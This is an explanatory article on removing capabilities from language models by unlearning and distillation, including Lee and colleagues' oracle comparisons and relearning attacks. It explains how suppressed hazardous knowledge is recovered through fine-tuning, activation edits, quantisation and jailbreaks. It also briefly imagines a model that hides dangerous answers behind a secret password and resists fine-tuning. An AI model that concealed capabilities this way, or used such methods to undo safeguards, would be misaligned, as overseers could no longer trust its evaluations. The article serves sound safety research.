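# Removing capabilities from language models by distillation, and cheaper approximations to it

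## What it means to remove a capability from a language model

Large language models learn many skills from their training text, including some that developers would rather they lacked. A model that has learned from virology papers can help a student revise, but it may also help someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove one capability from a trained model while keeping the others. The usual methods change the model's outputs but leave the mechanisms that produce them mostly intact, so a little further training tends to bring the capability back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposed an extra step, which is to train a new model to copy the outputs of the original once the original has stopped showing the capability. Whether this counts as removal depends on what the new model is compared with.

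### Weights, probabilities and training

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, often billions of numbers, fix how strongly each internal unit acts on the next, and whatever the model has learned is spread across them. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). The softmax formula turns the logits $z_v$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

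$$q_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

In pretraining, developers start with random weights, run the model over billions or trillions of examples, and keep adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, chosen dataset, such as radiological images or examples of polite refusal. Because it costs far less than pretraining, it is the natural choice for developers who want to change a finished model and for attackers who want to undo those changes.

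### The task

Lee and colleagues define robust unlearning as a problem with four inputs:

- a *reference model*, the original trained model, which has both wanted and unwanted capabilities;
- a *retain set*, examples of the capabilities to keep;
- a *forget set*, examples of the capability to remove;
- *training data*, a large body of text that nobody has sorted into wanted and unwanted.

The output is a new model with weights $\theta'$, and two measurements decide how good it is. One is its performance on the retained capabilities. The other is its performance on the unwanted capability after an attacker has tried to bring it out. If $A$ is the collection of attacks and $a(\theta')$ is the model after attack $a$, the goal is

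$$\text{retain}(\theta') \text{ high}, \qquad \max_{a \in A}\ \text{forget}\big(a(\theta')\big) \text{ low}.$$

The definition needs both the forget score and the retain score, because a model that produces noise on every prompt has a perfect forget score and only the retain score rules it out. Taking the maximum over $A$ means that the strongest attack counts, not the average one. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the attacks are relearning attacks, which fine-tune the model on forget-type data at several learning rates. The result is only as reliable as the collection $A$, since a stronger attack that nobody tried could still recover more of the capability.

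Much of the method's practical appeal comes from the fourth input. Sorting an entire pretraining corpus is a huge job, but the labelled retain and forget sets can be tiny. In the language experiments, they came to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

### Erasing records and removing capabilities

"Unlearning" has an older meaning, which comes from privacy law. Suppose someone invokes the European right to be forgotten and asks a company to delete her records, and the company has already trained a model on them. Here the target is a list of records. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the formal version. Let $D$ be the training set, $F \subset D$ the records to delete, and $\mathcal{L}(\Theta)$ the probability distribution over the models that a randomised training procedure can produce. Unlearning is exact if

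$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F}),$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model and $\Theta_{D \setminus F}$ is a model retrained from scratch without $F$. Exactness is rarely attainable for large models, so most work asks only that some distance between the two distributions stay below a tolerance $\tau$.

Perfect data deletion can completely fail to remove a capability. If a corpus contains a thousand chemistry textbooks, perfectly deleting one leaves the model's chemistry intact, because a model retrained without that book would have learned chemistry from the other 999. The forget set also plays a different role in capability removal. In Lee and colleagues' formulation, it only has to demonstrate the capability and need not have been part of the training data.

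Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for the privacy problem, partly because a capability has no clear boundary. If a model must "forget" bomb-making, somebody has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry too. They also object to how researchers measure success. A common benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Success means answering fewer questions correctly, which Yoon and colleagues classify as a measure of suppression. This second objection seems right whichever definition one prefers, because a model that refuses every question would do very well on that measure. Lee and colleagues keep the broader meaning of unlearning, which is changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen capability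 and keeps the others. But they also compare their results with a retrained model, which addresses part of the objection.

### Suppression and removal

Suppression means the model no longer shows the capability, but its weights still hold most of what is needed to recover it. Removal means the model relearns the capability about as slowly as a model that never had it would learn it. The two look the same on an ordinary test. Lee and colleagues found that even models with nearly identical outputs can relearn a capability at very different speeds.

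*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) provides a clear case of suppression, with a method that trains a model to forget everything outside one chosen domain. Fine-tuning such a model on 400 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, raised the success rate of attacks aimed at harmful output to about 40%. So few general-purpose examples could hardly have taught the model that much harmful material from nothing. The paper concludes that the method had suppressed the harmful capabilities but not fully erased them from the weights.

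An attacker may not need to retrain a model to recover an unlearned capability. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues filtered certain directions out of an unlearned model's internal activations while it ran, without changing its weights. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

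Shankar and colleagues add a level between suppression and removal, in which the knowledge is weaker but still present in the model. They reserve "true forgetting" for equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. None of the method families they review achieves this, but those families all edit an existing model in place, so the finding does not show whether training a new model would. True forgetting is also a stricter standard than removal, which concerns only how fast the capability comes back, something an experimenter can measure. Lowering the forget score before any attack is a poor substitute for slowing relearning. Another survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), warns that stronger suppression need not bring better removal.

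How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download this "open-weight" model, fine-tune it and share it, and the developer cannot recall it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove and estimates that the models trail the most capable closed models by 3 to 12 months. Suppression therefore gives very little protection against an attacker who has the weights and a few hours to work on them.

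With a closed model, the company keeps the weights and outsiders can only send prompts. Suppression is more useful here than in an open model, and the company can also add filters and watch for misuse. But the model is still not safe, because people can use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past its safeguards. Jailbreaks succeed less often than they used to, but still at a high rate according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Removal would protect a closed model too, since a jailbreak can only draw on what the weights contain, but the need is less pressing than for an open model.

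### The oracle model

Any model will learn Korean if someone trains it on enough Korean text. No unlearning method can prevent that, so relearning alone doesn't show that the removal failed. The relevant measure is how fast the model relearns Korean compared with a model trained from scratch.

Lee and colleagues call that comparison the oracle model. It is trained on the reference model's corpus after perfect data filtering, which removes all the content directly related to the unwanted capability. This is easy to arrange in a small experiment. If the unwanted capability is Korean and the Korean documents are stored separately, the experimenter can leave them out.

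Sorting a real corpus into harmful and harmless documents is difficult. Labelling is expensive, classifiers make mistakes, and whether a document is harmful can depend on its use. For example, an analysis of weaknesses in biothreat response could help a health ministry or an attacker. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that a model that learns efficiently might pick up a capability from just a few mislabelled examples. They cite GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English documents, which had apparently learned some basic French from scraps of it in those documents.

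Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that a filtering rule estimates which data teach the capability, which is only a proxy for what the finished model will know. This is true even if the classifier is very good. Outsiders can seldom check how well developers filter. Some developers have said publicly that they filter their pretraining data, but *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they judged the outcome. Filtering also comes too late for a model that already exists, because the developer would have to pretrain it again.

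Imperfect filtering still helps a lot. The *Singapore Consensus* calls the curation and filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Other methods can make a filtered model more resistant. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of a corpus and also, at intervals during pretraining, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At about one billion weights, the resulting model needed about 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as a model trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model. Their filter was an ordinary, fallible classifier, so they did not compare against a true oracle, but the result suggests treating the oracle as a standard for comparison rather than an upper limit on resistance.

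### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make a small, cheap model from a large one, and *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) lists uses from pretraining lightweight models to strengthening reasoning skills afterwards. Lee and colleagues, whose aim was not compression, used a student with the same architecture as the teacher.

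The training signal is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the teacher gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$ and the student gives it $q_v$, the forward KL divergence at one position in a text is, in the form that *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) uses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v\,(\log p_v - \log q_v).$$

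It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average of this quantity over many positions.

In this example, the vocabulary has three tokens and the prompt is "The cat sat on the". The table gives the divergence (with natural logarithms) between the teacher's fixed probabilities and those of three possible students.

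| | mat | floor | moon | Forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Student with logits 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.297 |
| Student with logits 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| Student that neglects "floor" | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.431 |

The student in the last row gives the right option the highest probability but still scores worse than one that guesses evenly. Forward KL heavily penalizes a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher rates as likely, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions and averages over the student's probabilities instead, which gives the same student a score of only 0.184. Researchers working on language models increasingly prefer reverse KL, according to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language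 Model Distillation* (2026), partly because a small student struggles to match every unlikely token in a big teacher's distribution. This is less of a concern when the student and teacher are the same size, and Lee and colleagues used forward KL.

The derivative of the forward KL with respect to the student's logit $z_v$ is $q_v - p_v$. For the evenly guessing student, the derivatives are −0.37, +0.13 and +0.23, so a training step that lowers the divergence raises the logit for "mat" and lowers the other two. The teacher's weights don't appear in the derivative, so they affect the student only through $p$.

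Suppose the prompt is instead "6 × 7 =", the three tokens are 42, 36 and 48, and the teacher has been through unlearning and gives each token a probability of one third. The teacher's weights may still contain everything needed for multiplication. But a student that also gives each token one third already has zero divergence from the teacher, and every derivative is zero, so this prompt teaches it nothing about the product. If the suppression were not quite complete and the teacher gave 42 a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each, training would push the student slightly towards the right answer, and such pushes could add up over millions of examples.

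Distillation trains the student only on the teacher's output probabilities, so the student may never learn a capability that remains in the teacher's weights but does not show in those probabilities.

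## Testing whether a capability is gone

To check whether a student lacks the capability, Lee and colleagues needed to compare it with true oracles, which are models that never learned the capability. They made these by training small models from scratch on data that was already sorted.

### The language and arithmetic settings

In the language setting, the model should keep English and lose Korean. The reference model has about 100 million weights and uses a scaled-down version of the architecture behind Gemma 2, Google's family of open-weight models. Lee and colleagues trained it on 2 billion tokens of web documents, half of them English and half Korean. The oracle has the same architecture, but they trained it on 1 billion tokens, all of them English.

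They measured performance in both languages by cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log q$ over held-out text, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. The reference model's loss on Korean was 3.47, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 3%. This is very weak by commercial standards, but the comparison only requires the reference model to be much better at Korean than the oracle.

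In the arithmetic setting, the model should keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. The reference model is larger, with about 300 million weights, and was trained on about 100 million tokens of arithmetic mixed with English text. A program generated the arithmetic, partly as equations such as "36 / 9 = 4" and partly as short word problems about sharing cookies or counting marbles. Addition and subtraction used whole numbers up to 50, and multiplication and division used whole numbers up to 20. After training, the reference model solved 87.5% of the addition and subtraction problems and 86.8% of the multiplication and division problems.

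Lee and colleagues built the two oracles slightly differently. For the arithmetic oracle, they replaced the multiplication and division with more English text, so it trained for the same 1,000 steps as the reference model. They did not replace the missing Korean for the language oracle, so it trained on half as many tokens as its reference model. This probably makes the comparison only slightly less reliable, since both language models saw the same amount of English.

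Small settings like these are easier than the real problem in at least one way. Korean has its own script, so Korean documents are easy to tell from English ones, whereas there is no clear line between dangerous virology and ordinary virology. Arithmetic is a somewhat better stand-in, because multiplication is repeated addition and word problems for all four operations use much the same English.

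### The relearning attack

The attacker fine-tunes the finished model on the forget data for 500 steps. In the language setting, each step uses 8 stretches of Korean text of up to 2,048 tokens each. The total is about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean that the reference model was trained on. In the arithmetic setting, the total is about 2 million tokens, with one part multiplication and division to three parts English. The experimenters measure the model's performance on held-out forget data every five steps.

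The result depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. A rate that is too low barely changes the model in 500 steps, and one that is too high can damage the model badly. Lee and colleagues ran the whole attack at ten learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$. At each measurement, they took the run that had gone best for the attacker. The table illustrates this with invented multiplication accuracies for three of the rates.

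| Learning rate | After 50 steps | After 200 steps | After 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10^{-5}$ | 5% | 20% | 58% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 30% | 62% | 70% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 45% | 50% | 48% |
| Best for the attacker | 45% | 62% | 70% |

No single run produced the bottom row. It describes an attacker who always happens to have picked the right learning rate.

Without a wide sweep over learning rates and training lengths, a defence can look much stronger than it is. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) attacked a model protected by RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text. After such a sweep, they matched the accuracy of the original model fine-tuned in the same way.

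A sweep over learning rates still covers only one kind of attack. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), another defence, holds up against some fine-tuning but fails against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains only a small number of weights. Lee and colleagues varied only the attack's learning rate in the language and arithmetic settings, but they used a more varied set of attacks on WMDP.

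### The robustness score

Relearning curves are hard to compare across many versions of a method, so Lee and colleagues also reduced them to one number. They used it for UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), a cheaper form of distillation in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher. If $P$ is a model's performance on the forget task after the relearning attack, the robustness score is

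$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearn-only}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearn-only}}}.$$

$P_{\text{unlearn-only}}$ is the value for the suppressed model before any distillation, and $P_{\text{filtered}}$ is the value for the oracle. A score of 0 means that the extra steps added no resistance to relearning, and a score of 1 means that the model resists relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data.

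Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the attack brings the suppressed model to 80% on multiplication, the UNDO model to 65% and the filtered model to 50%. The score is then

$$\frac{65 - 80}{50 - 80} = \frac{-15}{-30} = 0.5.$$

The same formula works in the language setting, where resistance means a higher loss instead of a lower accuracy, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

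The score gives a model's position between two other models after a particular attack, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of the multiplication ability has gone. The score becomes unreliable when those two models end up close together. If a longer attack brought the three models to 84%, 82% and 80%, the score would still be 0.5, but an error of one percentage point in the middle figure would move it by 0.25, compared with 0.03 in the first example. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds and reported the median, which reduces this kind of noise.

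The score also leaves out the retained capabilities, so it only means something next to the model's performance on addition or English.

### What slow relearning leaves open

A relearning attack brings out what the model already knows, but it also teaches the model new things. For arithmetic, the attack data contain about half a million tokens of multiplication and division, which is about 10,000 problems even at 50 tokens each. With whole numbers up to 20, there are only 400 different multiplications to learn, so a model that had never seen a multiplication sign could learn a good deal from the attack data. In the invented example, the filtered model's 50% would be entirely new learning.

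The oracle corrects for this because it is fine-tuned on the same data, but outside small settings there is usually no oracle. Deeb and Roger regard this as the main problem with measuring relearning speed. If a large pretrained model recovers a capability in 300 steps, you can't tell from that number alone whether the capability was still in the weights or 300 steps are enough to learn it from scratch.

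A model can also relearn slowly because it has a defence designed to make fine-tuning slow or difficult. Such a model could do well on the test while keeping all the dangerous information. In the discussion under his post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger imagines a model that answers hazardous questions only when the prompt contains a secret password. If fine-tuning could not get around the password, the model would appear to have lost information that is still in its weights. He doubts this will happen, because he considers lasting resistance to fine-tuning hopeless against an attacker with full access to the weights and decent resources.

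Distillation seems less open to this suspicion than most defences, because nothing in its objective rewards the student for being hard to fine-tune.

### Testing on held-out facts

Deeb and Roger propose a test in which the attacker's data cannot teach the answers. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but if it had been 1949, a model with no information about the founding should have come out of unlearning with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure removes the information completely if and only if

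$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are practically impossible to guess from one another.
2. Split them at random into a set $T$ and a set $V$, and apply the unlearning method to both.
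3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$.
4. Test it on $V$.

Since $T$ contains no clues about $V$, good performance on $V$ after fine-tuning on $T$ must come from information still in the weights. Fine-tuning on $T$ can recover that information because the unlearning method treated both sets the same way, and undoing its effect on one tends to undo it on the other.

The main experiments used Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, in its version with 8 billion weights. The facts included the years of major twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions taken out. Each set had 628 questions in $T$ and 157 in $V$. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not succeed just by disrupting one format. They measured success by the recovery rate:

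$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

The recovery rate on facts from pretraining was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, in models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. Much harsher unlearning did not solve the problem either.

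The 88% recovery rate needs a small correction for guessing. With four answer options, random guessing gets about 25% of questions right. If the original model scores 70%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 36%, not zero. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 62%. That is roughly four-fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing, which is still a very poor result for the unlearning methods.

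Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can find knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model some invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half, which left the layers that had learned the birthdays unchanged. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83%.

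The first version of Deeb and Roger's birthday data mistakenly contained duplicate names with different birthdays, which a reviewer noticed. After they corrected this, two of the three unlearning methods seemed to work on the birthdays, with recovery rates below 35%, about what guessing would give. Unlike the other facts, the model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them will overrate unlearning methods. The evidence comes from only one dataset, and a commenter on Roger's post suggested that it might matter more that the birthdays were random and unconnected. Lee and colleagues' settings avoid the problem either way, because their models learned Korean and multiplication during pretraining.

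The 88% figure is for methods from 2024. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The methods they compared included representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), an older method that pushes a model's internal activations on forget text towards a random direction, and a new combined method that steers unlearning away from the kinds of change that relearning reverses most easily. The table shows the percentage of held-out questions answered correctly.

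| Questions | Original model | RMU, before attack | RMU, after attack | New combination, before attack | New combination, after attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Years of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

These figures are accuracies, so they are not directly comparable with the recovery rates. Even so, the attacks recovered most of what RMU had hidden, while accuracy with the new combination stayed close to guessing. The combination lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by less than 1.5 points. The result is impressive, but Xiao and colleagues chose the attacks on their own method, and outsiders may find better ones, as happened with RepNoise.

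A good result on this test cannot prove that the facts were removed, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on $T$ might leave $V$ hidden. Another commenter on Roger's post worried that the test may instead be too strict. Cutting everything about Harry Potter out of a model might leave a gap of just the right shape, so that a little retraining restores the rest. Roger replied that if fine-tuning can fill the gap so easily, an attacker might be able to do the same. This seems right, at least if the aim is safety.

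But many capabilities can't be tested this way, because they don't consist of independent facts that can be split. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example, and both of Lee and colleagues' settings have the same problem. A model that practises 6 × 7 and 8 × 9 may get better at 7 × 8, and a page of Korean teaches grammar that helps with other pages. Relearning speed, measured against an oracle, is probably the best available test for such skills.

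### Attacks without the missing knowledge

An attacker can also fine-tune on data unrelated to the capability. Fan, Wang and colleagues compared this with ordinary relearning in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2027, first released in 2025). In one experiment, they unlearned a model with 14 billion weights using negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of forget text relative to the original model. The unlearned model answered 36% of the WMDP questions correctly. Fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another raised this to 70%, about as much as relearning on the forget data did. Like the recovery after fine-tuning on Alpaca, this is very strong evidence of suppression.

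A failure to restore the capability through unrelated fine-tuning is much less informative. After RMU, the same model scored between 32% and 36% throughout the unrelated fine-tuning, but relearning raised its score to 79%. An experimenter who had tried only the unrelated tasks would have thought RMU was robust.

Fan and colleagues also attacked twelve unlearning methods with prompts found by automated search, without changing the weights. Resistance to these prompts correlated more closely with resistance to relearning than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. They suggest this is because the prompts and the relearning data both relate directly to the forgotten material.

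Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, can undo unlearning by accident. Rounding the weights may cancel the small changes that unlearning made to them. When Fan and colleagues stored an NPO model at 4 bits, its score for remembering the contents of books it should have forgotten rose from 2.1 to 30.3. Accuracy on WMDP did not change, however, so quantisation seems an unreliable attack on hazardous knowledge. Fan and colleagues did not test edits to a model's internal activations, the technique Łucki and colleagues used to recover the WMDP biology answers.

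All these results also depend on how the experimenter asks the questions. NPO and RMU lowered multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP by similar amounts, but when Fan and colleagues asked for written answers, models trained with either method could produce nonsense, and NPO had done more general damage. In the experiment on a model with 14 billion weights, the two unlearned versions scored 72% and 76% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On mathematics problems that required a written solution, the RMU version scored 90% and the NPO version scored zero.

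Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate recovery. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found that an attack's apparent recovery of WMDP answers looked genuine in only 40–47% of cases. The other answers came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. The Korean and arithmetic tests avoid this problem because they aren't multiple-choice.

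## Making the teacher: suppressing the capability first

Lee and colleagues' basic procedure, Unlearn-and-Distill, suppresses the capability in the reference model, then uses the resulting model as the teacher for a randomly initialised student. Since the student learns only from the teacher's output probabilities, the teacher doesn't need to resist relearning. An ordinary unlearning method can therefore produce a good teacher if it suppresses the capability thoroughly.

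Lee and colleagues tried three such methods. Each fine-tunes the reference model on the sum of two losses, one to disrupt the forget capability and one to protect the retained capabilities.

### Gradient difference

Gradient difference (GradDiff) minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where both terms are cross-entropy losses. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark that uses facts about fictitious authors, credits the method to a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues. The minus sign makes training run backwards on the forget set, so each step lowers the probability of the token that actually came next.

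Suppose a model completes "6 × 7 =" with 42, 36 or 48, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The forget term changes their logits in proportion to −0.20, +0.15 and +0.05. The logit for 36 rises three times as much as the logit for 48 because 36 was already more likely, so its lead over 48 grows. After enough steps, the model gives 36 nearly all the probability.

The forget term has no built-in stopping point. In ordinary training, the gradient on the logits shrinks to zero as the model approaches the right answer, but here the gradient on the correct token's logit grows as that token's probability falls, and is largest when the model has already stopped giving the answer. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves for a simple type of network that the logits become large as this kind of training approaches the maximum loss. It also finds that the weights grew excessively under GradDiff, despite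 the retain term. Lee and colleagues trained for only 100 steps in the language setting and 10 in the arithmetic setting.

### Maximum entropy

Maximising entropy (MaxEnt) gives training a definite end point. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = L_{\text{uniform}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{uniform}}$ is a KL divergence that pulls the model's output on forget text towards the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every token in the vocabulary $V$ the same probability, $1/|V|$. The name comes from the entropy $H(q) = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v$, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Since

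$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, u) = \log|V| - H(q),$$

the divergence is zero exactly when the entropy is as high as possible. In the multiplication example, the model would end up giving 42, 36 and 48 a probability of one third each, and the push on the logits would then disappear.

An alternative is to imitate a model that never saw the forget data, but Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that nobody can predict what such a model would say. They tested a stand-in, a model fine-tuned on the TOFU data without the authors to be forgotten, and GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers about those authors to be hallucinations. An unlearning method that copied this behaviour perfectly would produce a model that often makes things up confidently. The uniform distribution is easier to specify and doesn't depend on the data.

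*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) recommends the opposite, lowering the entropy on forget questions, because someone who samples many answers from a spread-out distribution may eventually get the suppressed one. That worry is reasonable for a model that still gives the true answer 5% of the time, but much less so for one that spreads probability evenly over hundreds of thousands of tokens. For a teacher, either approach could work so long as the output doesn't depend on the right answer. For example, a teacher that gave the same fixed reply to every multiplication problem would also reveal nothing about multiplication.

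*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) argues that maximising entropy over the whole vocabulary takes too much computation and is unnecessary in practice, so it levels only the probabilities of the model's leading candidates. This would probably make a worse teacher. If the leading candidates are 42, 36 and 48, levelling them still narrows the answer down to three tokens, and a student would learn this from the teacher's probabilities.

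### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations. Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer when the model reads text $x$, and $M_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the activations of the reference model at the same layer. Let $u$ now stand for a fixed random vector of length 1. For a forget text $x_f$ and a retain text $x_r$, the loss has the form

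$$\|M_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \lambda\,\|M_\theta(x_r) - M_{\text{ref}}(x_r)\|^2,$$

where $c$ sets the length of the target vector and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain term. The first term pushes the activations on every forget text towards the same meaningless vector, and the second keeps them where they were on retain text. The right value of $c$ depends on the model. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes an adaptive variant that scales the target to the length of the reference model's activations on forget text.

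The RMU loss doesn't specify what the model should output. The later layers compute the output from a corrupted signal. Fan and colleagues looked at the logits of an RMU model on WMDP and found that the scores for the four answer options had a similar profile to the original model's but a different order. MaxEnt, by contrast, aims for a flat distribution.

A developer could instead train the model to refuse questions about the forbidden subject. Fan and colleagues tested three such methods by asking the models for written answers to WMDP questions and having another model check whether each response contained the correct answer. The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly, and the refusal-trained models still answered between 7% and 38% correctly. Refusal training would probably suit distillation badly anyway, because most of the distillation text is ordinary documents, which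 contain no question to refuse. The teacher might still predict the hazardous material in those documents as well as before.

### Choosing the settings

Lee and colleagues first tuned the main hyperparameters by hand. They then ran each method at eight learning rates and chose the rate that best balanced the retain and forget scores. The table shows some results from the language setting, where a good teacher has a low loss on English and a high loss on Korean.

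| Method | Learning rate | English loss | Korean loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | | 4.94 | 3.47 |
| GradDiff | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 5.03 | 30.56 |
| GradDiff | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 5.08 | 35.13 |
| MaxEnt | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 4.94 | 11.70 |
| MaxEnt | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 4.99 | 12.38 |
| RMU | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 5.46 | 7.27 |
| RMU | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 9.85 | 11.28 |

A model that guesses uniformly has a loss of $\ln|V|$, which is about 12.45 for Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. MaxEnt at a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$, the setting that Lee and colleagues chose, raises the Korean loss almost to this level. The correct Korean token gets on average (geometric mean) about 1.07 times the probability it would get from a uniform guess, compared with about 2.1 times at $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The higher learning rate raised the English loss by 0.05, which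 corresponds to a fall of about 5% in the typical probability of the correct English token.

This looks like a good trade-off, but $8 \times 10^{-5}$ was the highest rate in the sweep, so a slightly higher one might have been even better.

GradDiff raises the loss to 35.13, far above 12.45, which means the correct token typically gets a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. A model with no knowledge of Korean would have a much lower loss if it gave every token equal probability, so GradDiff's model must be putting high probability on wrong tokens. It could be using knowledge of Korean to avoid the correct token each time, or it could be putting nearly all the probability on one English token. The average loss can't distinguish between these two cases, so a higher loss here isn't evidence of a better teacher.

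RMU did worse than MaxEnt on both languages at every learning rate in the sweep. Even its gentlest setting badly damaged the model's English while leaving the correct Korean token about 180 times as likely as under a uniform guess.

The trade-off was harder in the arithmetic setting. Here the table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly.

| Method | Learning rate | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
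| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | | 87.5 | 86.75 |
| GradDiff | $7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 90.75 | 83.25 |
| GradDiff | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 81.5 | 1.5 |
| GradDiff | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 18.25 | 0 |
| GradDiff | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 80.25 | 28 |
| MaxEnt | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 86 | 12.75 |
| MaxEnt | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 80.75 | 1.75 |
| MaxEnt | $9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 79.5 | 1.25 |
| MaxEnt | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 4.5 | 1.5 |
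| RMU | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 75.75 | 22.75 |
| RMU | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 61.5 | 6.75 |
| RMU | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 44.25 | 2.5 |

Lee and colleagues chose MaxEnt at $9 \times 10^{-5}$, which lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction by 8 percentage points. Choosing $8 \times 10^{-5}$ instead would have made little difference. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a test of 400 problems. On a test of that size, the two settings would differ by five correct answers on the retained skills and two on the forgotten ones.

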